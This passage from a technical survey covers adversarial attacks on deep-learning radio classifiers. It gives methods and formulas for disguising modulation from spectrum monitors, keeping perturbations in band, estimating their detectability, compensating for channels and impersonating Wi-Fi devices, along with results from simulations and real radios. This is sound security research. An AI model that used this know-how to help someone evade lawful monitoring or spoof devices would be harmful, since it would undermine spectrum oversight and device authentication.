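
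With BPSK at a PSR of −8 dB, the sender needed about 2 dB more SNR to keep the bit error rate that an unperturbed signal has at 10 dB. A monitor with a clear signal then misidentified the modulation nearly every time, but one at an SNR of 10 dB was still right 20% of the time. Reducing that monitor's accuracy to zero took a PSR of −4 dB and about 4 dB of extra SNR, or two and a half times the transmit power. With QPSK, the same 4 dB increase brought accuracy below 20%.

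Denser modulations had more bit errors, even without noise. 8PSK signals had errors once the PSR reached −8 dB, and with 16-QAM about 16% of bits were wrong at −4 dB and about 25% at 0 dB. Flowers and colleagues found that attacks this strong could hurt the intended receiver more than the monitor. At the same bit error rate, the monitor was less accurate on a weaker signal with no perturbation, so a 16-QAM sender willing to accept this many errors would hide better by reducing power instead.

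Geometry explains most of this pattern. A receiver identifies each symbol by finding the nearest permitted point on the I/Q plane, so a perturbation causes an error only if it pushes the signal past the halfway line to a neighbouring point. The table gives the distance to that line as a share of the signal's root-mean-square amplitude, and the PSR at which a perturbation's amplitude equals that distance.

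| Modulation | Distance to the nearest boundary | Equivalent PSR |
|---|---|---|
| BPSK | 100% | 0 dB |
| QPSK | 71% | −3 dB |
| 8PSK | 38% | −8 dB |
| 16-QAM | 32% | −10 dB |
| 64-QAM | 15% | −16 dB |

These figures are approximate, because the receiver's filter averages over several samples and the perturbation is uneven, but they agree with the noiseless errors in 8PSK from −8 dB upwards. BPSK has a further advantage because its two points differ only in their I value, so the receiver can ignore Q, where the sign method puts half its power.

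Flowers and colleagues only measured the bit errors. Hameed, György and Gündüz (2019), in *The Best Defense Is a Good Offense*, put them into the objective:

$$\max_r\ \mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta,\,x+r+n_M,\,y)-\lambda\,e(x+r+n_R)\big],$$

where e is the share of bits that the receiver decodes wrongly and λ sets the price of an error. The difficulty is that e changes in jumps as single bits flip, so it has no useful gradient. Hameed and colleagues estimated one by trial. They moved the signal a little way along a random pattern of +1s and −1s, then the same distance the opposite way, ran the decoder both times and compared the error counts. They averaged the result over 400 patterns. A second version of the method needs no λ. It takes the gradient g of the classifier's loss and removes the part that lies along d, the direction of length one in which bit errors rise fastest:

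$$g'=g-(g\cdot d)\,d.$$

The simulated perturbation had 7% of the signal's energy, a PSR of about −11.5 dB, and the sender used an error-correcting code in which two thirds of the transmitted bits carried data. At an SNR of 20 dB, a simple version of the attack that ignored bit errors cut the monitor's accuracy from 99% to 2% on 8PSK and from nearly 100% to 7% on QPSK, but only to 76% on BPSK. BPSK tolerates perturbation best, yet it was among the hardest modulations to disguise at this strength. Random noise of equal energy had little effect on the monitor.

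The two error-aware versions fooled the monitor about as well at SNRs of 12 dB and above, with far fewer bit errors. For 64-QAM, errors were still much more common than without a perturbation, as expected from the table. A stronger code, in which only half of the transmitted bits carry data, eliminated these errors at SNRs of 16 dB or more but reduced the data rate by a quarter.

Estimating gradients for every block is slow, and a transmitter may have little computing power. DelVecchio, Flowers and Headley (2020), in *Effects of Forward Error Correction on Communications Aware Evasion Attacks*, trained a small network in advance to turn a normal signal into a disguised one in a single pass. Its training loss has three weighted parts:

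$$\mathcal{L}=\alpha\,\big[-\log(1-p_s)\big]+\beta\,\big[b\cdot\mathrm{EVM}\big]+\gamma\,\frac{E_r}{E_x}.$$

The first part penalises the monitor's confidence p_s in the true modulation. The second multiplies the bit error rate b by the error vector magnitude (EVM), the distance between the original and altered symbols. The EVM has a gradient, so it provides the direction of the training update, while b scales its size. The third part is the PSR as a plain number.

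When the sender used a simple error-correcting code and the network trained with it, the receiver reached a bit error rate of one in a thousand at an SNR 1.5 to 2 dB lower than without coding. Some of this gain comes from the code itself, but training with the code also reduced errors when both versions transmitted coded signals, so the network had learned to put its changes where the code could correct them. The drawback was a slight rise in the monitor's accuracy.

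### Filters and spectral shape

A receiver's filter passes the signal's band and rejects the rest, so a perturbation outside the band barely affects the receiver. Training that protects only the bit error rate therefore tends to push the perturbation out of the band. *Investigating a Spectral Deception Loss Metric for Training Machine Learning-based Evasion Attacks* (DelVecchio, Arndorfer and Headley, 2020) compared a network trained only on the communication part of the loss with one trained only on the power part. The bit error rates and the monitor's accuracy were nearly the same for both, but the first network put much of its perturbation into side lobes, the frequencies on either side of the band. A monitor can filter those out too, and their unusual shape might reveal that something is wrong.

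That paper's remedy replaces the power part with a term that compares the Fourier transforms of the perturbation and the signal. One version uses squared differences, which vanish when the perturbation is an exact copy of the signal. Adding a copy only strengthens the signal, which may be why the bit error rate returned to its theoretical value when the researchers trained on this term alone. Another version gives less weight to large differences. It kept more of the perturbation in band but caused many more bit errors until the researchers shifted weight from evasion to communication. They judged the spectral shape mainly by looking at plots, so the test still relied partly on human visual judgment.

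Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Spectrum Focused Frequency Adversarial Attacks for Automatic Modulation Classification*, made the out-of-band share the quantity to minimise:

$$\min_r\ \frac{E_{\text{out}}(r)}{E(r)}\quad\text{subject to}\quad l(x+r)\neq y,\ \ \lVert r\rVert_\infty\le\zeta.$$

One algorithm starts with random values at the frequencies that the signal occupies and zeros at all others. An inverse Fourier transform turns these into a waveform, which the algorithm clips to the size limit ζ and adds to the signal. Clipping is the only step that can put energy out of band. The algorithm then computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the frequency values, adjusts them and repeats.

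The tests all assumed direct access. On 80 simulated signals, about a hundredth of the new attack's perturbation energy fell outside the signal's band, compared with a quarter to a third for the fast gradient sign method, projected gradient descent and a universal perturbation. White noise spread evenly over the same recordings would have had about three quarters of its energy outside the band, so the older attacks also concentrated their energy on the signal's frequencies. The new attack was the strongest of the four, except above an SNR of 10 dB, where projected gradient descent did slightly better.

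Wen and colleagues tested what an actual filter does. Since a linear filter H acts separately on the signal and the perturbation, the attacker's aim becomes

$$\max_r\ L\big(\theta,\,H(x)+H(r),\,y\big).$$

They modified projected gradient descent by filtering the gradient at every step. They also limited the perturbation in time, using Grad-CAM, a method that estimates which parts of an input most influence a classifier. They set the perturbation to zero wherever the estimated influence was less than 60% of the way from its minimum to its maximum for that recording.

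At a PSR of −20 dB, a filter in front of the classifier cut the success rates of four older attacks from over 90% to between 41% and 45%. The new attack's success rate fell from 93% to 90%, and stayed between about 88% and 90% with other filter types and bandwidths.

The filter removed surprisingly little of the older perturbations. Relative to the signal, they lost between 1.3 and 1.6 dB, or 25% to 31% of their power, yet their success rate fell by half. The classifier was probably especially sensitive to the frequencies that the filter removed. A PSR measured before filtering would not show this. Wen and colleagues therefore measure the ratio after filtering, and count a perturbation as better concealed when more of its power gets through. "Concealed" here means that a filter does not stop the perturbation. An analyst might still notice it, and the additional power left after filtering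 would make it easier to notice.

### Is a perturbation below the noise undetectable?

A perturbation-to-noise ratio (PNR) below 0 dB may be enough to hide a perturbation over a few samples, but averaging over a longer period could reveal the steady power it adds, because random noise averages out.

Suppose an observer measures the average power of n complex samples of Gaussian noise. The measurement varies at random by a fraction 1/√n of the noise power. A perturbation that itself looks like noise raises the average by a fraction ρ, which is the PNR as a plain number. The rise, as a multiple of the random variation, is

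$$d=\rho\sqrt{n}.$$

At d = 3, an observer who sets a threshold halfway between the two expected averages is right about 93% of the time. Reaching d = 3 takes 900 samples at a PNR of −10 dB and 90,000 at −20 dB. A receiver taking a million samples a second collects 90,000 in less than a tenth of a second. A single recording of 128 samples at a PNR of −10 dB gives d = 1.1, which is too low for a reliable decision. A perturbation that is hard to detect in the short stretch a classifier sees can therefore be easy to detect over a whole transmission.

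Detection is much easier if the observer knows the pattern. An observer with a correctly aligned copy of a universal perturbation can correlate it with the recording. Then d becomes √(2nρ), and the number of samples needed falls from 90,000 to 450. Training a perturbation to resemble Gaussian noise would remove other clues but not the added power.

These figures assume that the observer has already subtracted the signal and knows the noise power. An observer who can decode the transmission can rebuild the clean waveform and subtract it, though an imperfect estimate of the channel leaves a residue. But if the observer knows only that the noise power lies in a range 1 dB wide, a perturbation can raise the measured power by up to 26%, a PNR of about −6 dB, without leaving that range, and no amount of averaging will reveal it.

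The mathematics of covert communication, which studies how to hide that anyone is transmitting at all, leads to the same dependence on time. To hold d constant as n grows, the sender must reduce ρ in proportion to 1/√n. Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012), in *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels*, proved what follows for hidden messages in Gaussian noise. In n uses of the channel, a sender can deliver a number of bits proportional to √n. Anyone who tries to send more will either be detected or leave the receiver with errors. Wang, Wornell and Zheng (2015), in *Fundamental Limits of Communication with Low Probability of Detection*, found the same scaling when they required the relative entropy D to be small. For a weak noise-like perturbation, D is about nρ²/2, so the limit D ≤ δ allows

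$$\rho\le\sqrt{2\delta/n}.$$

*Low Probability of Detection Communication* (2019) notes that this square root law fails for some other kinds of channel. The law also concerns a transmission hidden in noise, whereas an adversarial perturbation accompanies a signal that everyone can detect. It applies to such perturbations only to the extent that the observer can remove that signal.

Some claims of undetectability rest on much weaker evidence. *GAN-based Generator of Adversarial Attack on Intelligent End-to-End Autoencoder-based Communication System* (2025) concerns radios in which one neural network encodes messages and another decodes them. Its evidence that the decoder cannot notice the attack is a plot in which the clean and perturbed waveforms almost overlap, at an SNR of 8 dB and a PNR of 0 dB. At that PNR, the perturbation doubles the power that remains after the signal is removed, and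 d is about 11 for only 128 samples.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Disruption*, consider several attackers, each aiming at a different receiver of this type, and adjust the attackers' powers so that less of each attack leaks to the wrong receiver. They maximise the strength of each perturbation at its target divided by leakage plus noise. This ratio favours stronger perturbations and does not include any detector's error rate. A later stage trains the perturbations against a network that classifies signals as attacked or clean. Fooling that network is evidence that attacked signals resemble clean ones, but a detector trained afterwards might still tell them apart.

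Statistical tests can also expose changes that are nearly invisible in a plot. Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller perturbed a QPSK signal so slightly that its waveform almost coincided with the original. They then computed each recording's ratio of peak power to average power, which has a typical distribution for each modulation. In groups of 200 recordings, the probability of seeing such a large difference between clean and perturbed signals by chance was below one in ten thousand for BPSK, QPSK and 8PSK. It was about 1.4% for 16-QAM, which is weaker evidence. The test needs many recordings of the same modulation, so it would not detect a single short attack.

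A perturbation that doesn't stop the receiver from decoding the signal can still be conspicuous. In a BPSK example at a PSR of −10 dB, Flowers and colleagues saw a square-cornered wave in the Q samples, which are close to zero in a clean signal.

### Perturbation as protection from eavesdropping

When a sender perturbs its own signal to protect it, the monitor's operator will call this an attack, while the sender may regard it as privacy. Flowers and colleagues take neither side. Hameed and colleagues present their perturbation as a defence against an eavesdropper, who has to tune in, detect the signal, work out its features and demodulate it. Encryption protects the demodulated bits, but some cheap devices cannot run strong encryption, and an encrypted link can still be jammed. Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller describe a jammer that monitors for BPSK, which many packets use in their opening section,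 and transmits only when it detects it. A packet disguised as another modulation could get through.

Altering a signal can also protect other kinds of information. *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (2025), a survey, covers ways of altering radio signals so that eavesdroppers cannot infer people's behaviour from them. To protect transmissions that a neural network decodes, *DeepGuard* (2025) alters the preamble, the known pattern that receivers use to estimate the channel. An eavesdropper who expects the standard preamble estimates the channel wrongly and decodes a distorted message. DeepGuard limits the changes in amplitude and phase so that the legitimate receiver still works.

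Such protection may not last if the eavesdropper adapts. When Hameed and colleagues trained the monitor on signals at 21 noise levels, starting with the cleanest, its accuracy stayed above 60% even against an idealised perturbation computed with knowledge of the noise. In *Robust Eavesdropping in the Presence of Adversarial Communications for RF Fingerprinting*, Yuan and Sahay (2025) argue that perturbations occupy limited regions of time and frequency that matter little for identifying devices by their radio fingerprints. They built a classifier for the eavesdropper that uses time-frequency data. On recordings of real Wi-Fi transmissions, it identified trusted devices about as well as the intended receiver did. However, the sender in these tests did not know of the eavesdropper's method and so could not design a perturbation against it.

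In *Secure Communication via Modulation Order Confusion*, Wang and Wang (2026) object that perturbations always raise the receiver's bit error rate and do little against classifiers built on expert-designed statistics. The second objection is too broad, since Hameed and colleagues also lowered the accuracy of a decision tree that used such statistics.

Wang and Wang's own method changes the modulation. To disguise QPSK as 16-QAM, the sender replaces each of the four QPSK points with one of the four 16-QAM points in the same quadrant, chosen at random. Measured as a perturbation of QPSK, this has a PSR of about −6 dB. If all four choices are equally likely, the result is a genuine 16-QAM signal. The accuracy of four neural classifiers in identifying this signal as QPSK fell to zero as the SNR rose. Better training would not help, because the transmitted points contain no trace of the original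 modulation. A receiver that knows the grouping can still undo the change, with a bit error rate between those of QPSK and 16-QAM.

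## Why do perturbations that work on recorded signals often fail over the air?

A perturbation added to a stored recording reaches the model as the attacker computed it, but a transmitted one arrives rotated, delayed and filtered, at a strength the attacker may not know, and combines with a signal the attacker could not see in advance. *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Modulation Classifier over Wireless Channels* (Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues, 2020) showed in simulation that a weak perturbation designed without regard to the attacker's channel has almost no effect. Some newer work still describes the simpler case, such as a 2025 paper by Owfi and colleagues that defines an attack as a perturbation added to the original signal.

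### The signal that reaches the model

When a separate device transmits a perturbation r on top of a sender's signal x, the monitor receives

$$z=h*x+g*r+n,$$

where h and g, the sender's and the attacker's channels, can now include reflections, and n is noise. The symbol ∗ stands for convolution, which adds up delayed and scaled copies of a signal. If each signal takes a single path, sample number k is

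$$z[k]=h\,x[k]+|g|\,e^{j(p+2\pi fk)}\,r[k-\tau]+n[k].$$

The attacker's channel scales the perturbation's amplitude by |g| and shifts its phase by p. The delay τ is the timing error in samples, and f is the difference between the two transmitters' carrier frequencies in cycles per sample. The model's input is P(z), where P is the receiver's filtering and other processing.

A sender that perturbs its own signal has an easier task than a separate device trying to perturb that signal. The sender's signal and perturbation travel through the same channel, so they stay aligned with each other, although the pair may still reach the model rotated or shifted.

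The separate device also can't receive x in time to compute a perturbation for it, so in practice it needs a universal perturbation, which usually takes more power. Some simulations give the attacker the exact received signal, including its noise, which no real device could know beforehand.

### A random phase

The phase p depends on the exact distance the perturbation travels. At 2.4 GHz, a frequency used by Wi-Fi, the wavelength is 12.5 cm, so lengthening the path by about 6 cm reverses the sign of every sample in the perturbation. *Robust Adversarial Attacks Against DNN-Based Wireless Communication Systems* (Bahramali, Nasr and colleagues, 2021) assumes that the attacker cannot control p, because that would probably require close coordination with the devices under attack.

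The cost of a wrong phase follows from the gradient of the loss. Write the gradient at each sample as a complex number,

$$G[k]=\frac{\partial L}{\partial I[k]}+j\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial Q[k]}.$$

If the perturbation is small and arrives at full strength and on time, it changes the loss by

$$\Delta L(p)\approx \operatorname{Re}\sum_k \overline{G[k]}\;e^{jp}\,r[k],$$

where the bar reverses the sign of the imaginary part. The best perturbation of length ε points along the gradient, so r = εG/‖G‖₂. Substituting this gives

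$$\Delta L(p)\approx \varepsilon\,\lVert G\rVert_2\cos p .$$

A rotation of 60° halves the effect, which is like losing 6 dB of power, and a rotation of 90° removes it. Beyond 90° the cosine is negative, so the perturbation makes the classifier more confident of the right answer. If all phases are equally likely, the average change is

$$\frac{1}{2\pi}\int_0^{2\pi}\varepsilon\,\lVert G\rVert_2\cos p\;dp=0 .$$

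Any other fixed perturbation gives a cosine with a different starting angle, and its average is also zero.

This result holds only while the loss is close to linear. For a larger perturbation, the curvature of the loss matters too. If H is the matrix of second derivatives and r⊥ is the perturbation rotated by 90°, the average becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_p[\Delta L]\approx\tfrac14\left(r^{\mathsf T}Hr+r_\perp^{\mathsf T}Hr_\perp\right),$$

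with r and r⊥ written as lists of real numbers. Reversing the perturbation's sign leaves these terms unchanged, so they don't cancel. They grow with the square of the amplitude, which is why a strong perturbation can still do damage at a random phase.

Labels can also change even when the average change in the loss is zero. Suppose the model is linear and the attacker uses twice the amplitude needed at the ideal phase. The label then changes whenever cos p exceeds one half, where p is the offset from the ideal phase. This happens for a third of all phases. In a linear model with two classes, the share can never exceed half, because the opposite of any phase that helps the attacker helps the classifier. A real classifier has more classes, so a reversed perturbation may push the signal into a different wrong class.

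Random phase is mainly a problem for perturbations computed for one particular signal. A universal perturbation keeps the same average success rate under random phase if the recordings used to build it arrive at all phases and the classifier treats phase-rotated copies of a signal alike, because rotating the perturbation is then equivalent to rotating the recordings. The extra power such a perturbation needs already accounts for random phase.

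### Errors in timing and frequency

Flowers and colleagues simulated timing and frequency errors for a sender that perturbs its own signal. The attacker had full knowledge of the classifier and computed a separate perturbation for each block of 128 samples. The classifier divided the received stream into blocks that started at different samples from the attacker's.

Such a mismatch is almost certain in practice. A receiver that starts recording only when the power in a band crosses a threshold may start late. Some classifiers also take overlapping blocks to compare several views of a signal, or skip parts of the stream to keep up.

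At a PSR of −12 dB, a shift of four samples raised the classifier's accuracy by about 20 percentage points. Accuracy on unperturbed signals barely changed. Increasing the shift beyond eight samples, the length of one symbol, weakened the attack only slightly more.

A four-sample shift leaves 124 of the 128 samples in the same block, so most of the perturbation is still there and still aligned with the signal, but its position in the network's input has changed. The convolutional layers respond to a pattern the same way wherever it occurs, but the fully connected layer after them has different weights for different positions, which probably explains much of the perturbation's loss of effect. A perturbation sent by a separate device would also shift relative to the signal, so it needs the tolerance to shifts that the universal perturbation from 2018 has.

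Flowers and colleagues tested the effect of frequency errors on a classifier trained on five modulations with frequency offsets of up to 1% of the sample rate in either direction. They tested offsets of up to 2.5%, in steps of 0.1%, at SNRs of 10 and 20 dB. The classifier handled unperturbed signals well within the range it was trained on, but an offset of only 0.1% raised its accuracy on perturbed signals by about 10 percentage points.

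A frequency offset of 0.1% rotates the signal by 0.36° per sample, or 46° over a block of 128 samples. If the rotation continues from one block to the next, eight blocks cover the full circle, so even a tiny frequency error would expose the perturbations to every phase. This may be why the smallest offset tested had such a clear effect. The signal and the perturbation rotated together in this experiment, so the classifier evidently responded somewhat differently to rotated copies of the same input.

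When the perturbation comes from a separate device, the frequency difference also turns it relative to the signal. The first-order effect can then be calculated if the classifier is equally sensitive to all N samples. Even with the best starting phase, the share of the effect that remains is

$$\left|\frac{\sin(\pi fN)}{\pi fN}\right| .$$

For 128 samples, this is 97% at a frequency offset of 0.1% of the sample rate but 19% at 1%, where the perturbation's phase rotates more than a full turn during the recording and its parts mostly cancel. At a million samples a second and a 2.4 GHz carrier, a 1% offset is an error of about four parts per million, well within the normal error of cheap oscillators. The problem is worse for longer recordings because the phase has more time to drift.

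### Fading, filters and equalisers

When a signal arrives by many reflected paths, the reflections can reinforce or cancel one another, so the received power varies. In Rayleigh fading, a standard model for channels with no dominant path, the power is at least 10 dB below its average about 10% of the time. An attacker can transmit more power to allow for these fades, but the perturbation will then be conspicuous when the channel is good. If the reflections arrive at noticeably different times, the channel also affects each frequency differently, and correcting a single phase is no longer enough.

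The receiver's filter removes the part of a perturbation outside the signal's band. Flowers and colleagues mention that power amplifiers and converters can also alter the perturbation. Amplifiers distort strong signals, and converters round each sample to one of a limited number of levels. Rounding is rarely a serious obstacle at the perturbation strengths used in most studies. The rounding error of an 8-bit converter is about 50 dB below a sine wave that fills its range, while most attacks have used a PSR between −30 and 0 dB.

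Many receivers also use an equaliser, which estimates the sender's channel from a known part of the transmission and reverses its effect. With a single path and a perfect estimate, the model's input becomes

$$\frac{z}{h}=x+\frac{g}{h}\,r+\frac{n}{h}.$$

When the receiver equalises the signal, an attacker using a separate device has to know the ratio of its own channel, g, to the transmitter's channel, h. Its own channel is hard to measure, and h is harder still because it belongs to a link between two other devices. If the sender perturbs its own signal, g equals h, so the perturbation is intact after equalisation.

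### Allowing for the attacker's channel

If the attacker knows g, the perturbation can compensate for it. Kim and colleagues model the channel as one complex number g[k] for each sample. An obvious method is to divide the desired perturbation by g[k], so that it arrives with the right shape. This spends most of the power on samples where the channel is weakest. The better method follows from the first-order change in the loss:

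$$\Delta L\approx\operatorname{Re}\sum_k\overline{G[k]}\,g[k]\,r[k].$$

For a fixed transmit power, this sum is largest when r[k] is proportional to the gradient multiplied by the complex conjugate of the channel,

$$r[k]\propto\overline{g[k]}\,G[k].$$

Multiplying by the channel's conjugate cancels the phase rotation and puts more power where the channel is strong. Suppose two samples have equal gradients, and the channel's gain is 1 for one and 0.1 for the other. At equal transmit power, multiplying by the conjugate changes the loss about five times as much as dividing by the channel does.

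Kim and colleagues tested these ideas on VT-CNN2 with RML2016.10a and simulated Rayleigh fading at an SNR of 10 dB. The conjugate method clearly outperformed division. It did even better when it aimed for any wrong label instead of a specific one, probably because an attack with a chosen target has only ten possible directions when there are eleven modulations. A longer study, Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues (2020), in *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers*, compared attackers with different amounts of knowledge:

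| What the attacker knows | Simulated result |
|---|---|
| Model and exact received signal, but ignores the channel | Close to no attack at low power |
| Model, exact received signal and exact channel | Large fall in accuracy |
| Model, exact channel and 40 earlier recordings | Best of the attacks with limited knowledge |
| Model and the channel's statistical distribution | Weaker than with the exact channel |
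| Surrogate with the same architecture but different training data | Similar to knowing only the distribution |
| Surrogate with an extra hidden layer | At high power, about as weak as ignoring the channel |

An attacker who knew the exact channel but not the signal did better than one who knew the exact signal but only the channel's distribution. Measuring the channel may therefore help an attacker with a separate transmitter more than predicting the signal would. But a monitor that only listens transmits nothing the attacker could use to measure its channel.

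For an attacker who knows only the channel's distribution, Kim and colleagues compute perturbations for many random channels and use the direction these perturbations have most in common. In ordinary Rayleigh fading, all phases are equally likely, so the first-order effect of any such perturbation averages to zero. Any success must come from favourable phases, curvature in the loss, or a simulated channel whose phase is not fully random.

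All of these attacks were simulated and assumed that the perturbation arrived exactly synchronized with the signal, even when the attacker had limited knowledge of the channel or the model.

A perturbation built for one channel is also of little use in another. In the longer study, a perturbation designed for one receiver had no effect on a second receiver with a different channel. To fool both with one transmission, Kim and colleagues combined the gradients from the two receivers, each weighted by its own channel. Equal weights worked best when the two channels had the same statistics. When one channel was stronger on average, giving more weight to the weaker one worked better. A network of monitors in different places is harder to fool than a single monitor, because the attacker must know every channel and divide the same power among them.

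### Several antennas

More antennas give the attacker more channels to choose from. Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues tested this on the same classifier and data in *Adversarial Attacks with Multiple Antennas Against Deep Learning-Based Modulation Classifiers* (2020). The attacker knew the model, the received signal and every channel, and the perturbation was again synchronised with the signal.

Adding attackers in different places did not lower the classifier's accuracy when they split a fixed total power equally. The attackers didn't coordinate, and each chose its own wrong label, so their perturbations could pull the signal in different directions.

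A single attacker with two antennas had better options, but not every way of dividing the power helped. Giving more power to the weaker channel was worse than using one antenna, and giving more to the stronger channel was at best about equal to using one. Using only the better antenna for the whole recording gave a slight improvement. Switching to the antenna with the stronger channel at every sample gave a large one. More antennas increased this gain, though less so when the perturbation was already strong.

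That gain depends on the unusual assumption that the better antenna can change many times within 128 samples. Real channels often stay nearly constant over such a short time. When they do, choosing the stronger antenna for each sample is the same as choosing it once for the whole recording, and only the slight improvement remains.

### Averaging over random distortions

An attacker who can't measure the distortions can instead look for a perturbation that works under many of them. The method comes from attacks on cameras. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, called it expectation over transformation. They choose a set T of distortions t that an image might undergo, such as rotation, rescaling, changes of light and camera noise, and maximise the average score of a chosen wrong label y′:

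$$\max_{x'}\ \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\log P(y'\mid t(x'))\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[d(t(x'),t(x))\big]<\varepsilon .$$

Here d measures visible difference. At each step, the algorithm draws a few random distortions, computes the gradient through each one and averages the gradients.

Athalye and colleagues had full knowledge of the image classifier they attacked. In simulation, their altered images received the chosen wrong label under 96% of random distortions. They then 3D-printed a turtle with an altered surface pattern and photographed it from 100 viewpoints. The classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 photographs, a turtle in 2 and something else in 16. A printed baseball, altered to be classified as an espresso, received that label in 59 photographs and the correct one in 10. They found that a perturbation generally has to be larger to work under a wider range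 of distortions.

The radio version of the method maximises the average loss over everything the attacker does not know:

$$\max_r\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\,h,\,g,\,p,\,f,\,\tau,\,n}\big[L(\theta,P(z),y)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\lVert r\rVert_2\le\varepsilon .$$

The method works well for a sender that perturbs its own signal, because the signal and the perturbation undergo the same distortions, as the turtle and its pattern do. It works less well for a separate transmitter, whose perturbation arrives with a random phase relative to the signal and can be reversed. This would be like swapping the light and dark areas of the turtle's pattern while leaving the rest of the turtle unchanged, which a different camera angle or poor light never does. Averaging over all phases removes the perturbation's first-order effect, so the optimiser can use only the weaker effects that remain. It can still find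 the best perturbation for a random phase, but that perturbation needs more power than one designed for a known phase.

Bahramali and colleagues use this kind of averaging for a separate transmitter. They train a network to produce many different universal perturbations and rotate them by random phases during training. The attacker then sends a different one each time, so a defender who has learned one pattern cannot remove the others by subtracting it. In a simulated test against a defender who tried this, the attack reduced a modulation classifier's accuracy from 69% to 23%, while a single universal perturbation reduced it only to 67%. Most of that difference probably comes from the variety of the perturbations, so it is weak evidence of how much the random rotations helped.

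### One formulation for jamming and imitation

Restuccia, D’Oro and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized Wireless Adversarial Deep Learning*, combined the channel, the receiver's processing and the limits on the attacker in one optimisation problem. It covers two kinds of attack. In the first, the attacker transmits a perturbation on top of someone else's signal, as in the equation for z above. In the second, the attacker transmits alone and alters its own signal so that the model mistakes it for another device's. Both have the form

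$$\max_{\phi}\ \sum_{s=1}^{S}\sum_{c}\omega_c\,f_c(z_s)\quad\text{subject to}\quad u(z_s)\le 0 .$$

The variable φ describes what the attacker controls, and f_c is the model's score for class c. The sum over s covers S different recordings so that one solution works for many inputs. The conditions u can limit power, bit errors or anything else the attacker chooses. The weights ω_c set the attack's goal. A targeted attack gives the desired class a weight of +1 and the true class a weight of −1. Both are needed because raising the desired class's score from 0.1 to 0.4 doesn't change the model's prediction if the true class still scores 0.6.

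For imitation, φ is a short filter that replaces each transmitted sample with a weighted sum of that sample and the few before it:

$$\hat x[k]=\sum_{m=0}^{M-1}\phi_m\,x[k-m].$$

A filter can strengthen, weaken or rotate a signal while keeping its data readable. A channel changes a signal in similar ways, so the attacker can partly correct for the channel with the same few numbers that define the filter.

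The large tests simulated attacks on real recordings. One fingerprinting dataset came from 500 Wi-Fi devices and another from 500 aircraft broadcasting their positions. The modulation tests used the 24 types in RML2018.01A. The attacker knew each model's weights and used its own channel in the gradient calculation. The attacker repeated a short jamming waveform continuously, so it did not need perfect timing.

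Jamming reduced the modulation classifier's accuracy from 60% to about 20% with no fading, and to about 30% with fading and a strong attacker signal. For the ten Wi-Fi devices that the fingerprinting model recognised best, accuracy fell in some cases from 70% to 20%. These devices were also the easiest to imitate, with success rates of up to 62%. The attacker could not imitate the ten devices that the model recognised worst, because the model had not learned distinguishing features for the attacker to copy.

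Some of these perturbations were large. Restuccia and colleagues limited their amplitude, but raised the limit as high as 30 when the attacker's channel was weak. If the original signals had an average power of 1, a waveform at that limit would have a PSR of about 30 dB when transmitted and 10 dB after the simulated path loss of 20 dB. Because its datasets were fixed recordings, the 2020 paper gives no bit error rates, and the limit on bit errors in its formulation went untested.

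*Generalized Wireless Adversarial Deep Learning* (Restuccia, D'Oro and colleagues, 2022), an extended version, adds an experiment with real transmissions, though with only five legitimate radios, all of the same model. A classifier trained to tell them apart was right 59% of the time. The experiment then used five other radios to impersonate them. These succeeded 20% of the time when transmitting their own signals, no better than chance, and only 30% of the time when replaying recordings of the legitimate radios.

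Restuccia and colleagues attribute the poor result of replaying to the channel, which is a likely cause. But the recordings had also passed through an eavesdropper's receiver and then a different transmitter. Each adds its own imperfections to the signal, and the classifier relies on imperfections to identify it.

They next trained a network of adjustable filters, called FIRNet, to alter the attackers' Wi-Fi signals. FIRNet has no access to the classifier's weights, but its training uses the scores the classifier gives to the signals it receives. With tight limits on the filter, the classifier assigned all the altered signals to a single device. The success rate rose to 79% with looser limits, and reached 97% with 20 filter weights and the loosest limits.

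The feedback lets FIRNet learn the combined effect of the channel, the hardware and the receiver's processing without measuring each separately. A real receiver would seldom output its scores to an attacker. Restuccia and colleagues suggest that the attacker could instead watch whether the receiver acknowledges each packet, which gives only one bit per packet. The antennas hung from an office ceiling, so the channel probably changed little between training and testing. The attackers also transmitted alone, so the receiver could synchronise with their signals and equalise them as usual. It would not do this for the signal of a device trying to perturb someone else's transmission.

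## What attacks have been demonstrated with real radio equipment?

Researchers have sent adversarial perturbations between real radios to mislead models that recognise modulations, identify transmitters, predict channels and detect drones. These experiments are few and took place at short range in favourable conditions. Many other papers use recordings of genuine transmissions but add the perturbation in software. These direct-access attacks do not test whether the perturbation would survive the channel and the receiver's processing.

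In 2019, Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller considered it unclear whether radio adversarial examples would still work after transmission, and their tests used synthetic data. Restuccia and colleagues partly answered this question in 2022 with their FIRNet experiment, but its radios transmitted alone and did not have to disrupt anyone else's signal.

### Modulation classifiers

Sandler, Relich and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time Over-the-air Adversarial Perturbations for Digital Communications using Deep Neural Networks*, attacked modulation classifiers with two software-defined radios, which do most of their signal processing in software. One residual network was trained on the 24 modulations in the RML2018.01A dataset. A second, more than 99% accurate, was trained on signals the researchers generated so that they knew the transmitted bits and could count errors. The attacker had full access to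 both networks and used universal perturbations, one for all signals or one for each modulation, so the transmitter only had to add stored numbers to its signal.

The radios stood 4 to 16 feet (1.2 to 4.9 m) apart in line of sight, and one more test at 16 feet had no line of sight. The signals from RML2018.01A all had an SNR above 25 dB before transmission. Compared with simulation, transmission over 4 feet lowered the classifier's accuracy by 5.4% on clean signals and by 3.7% on perturbed ones. If the channel had weakened the attack, accuracy on perturbed signals should have risen. Moving the radios farther apart changed both figures by less than 1%.

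This was a mild test of the channel. The received signal weakened by 11.8 dB over the range of distances, almost exactly the 12 dB expected in open space when distance quadruples, so reflections and obstacles probably had little effect. The signal and its perturbation also came from the same transmitter, which kept them aligned.

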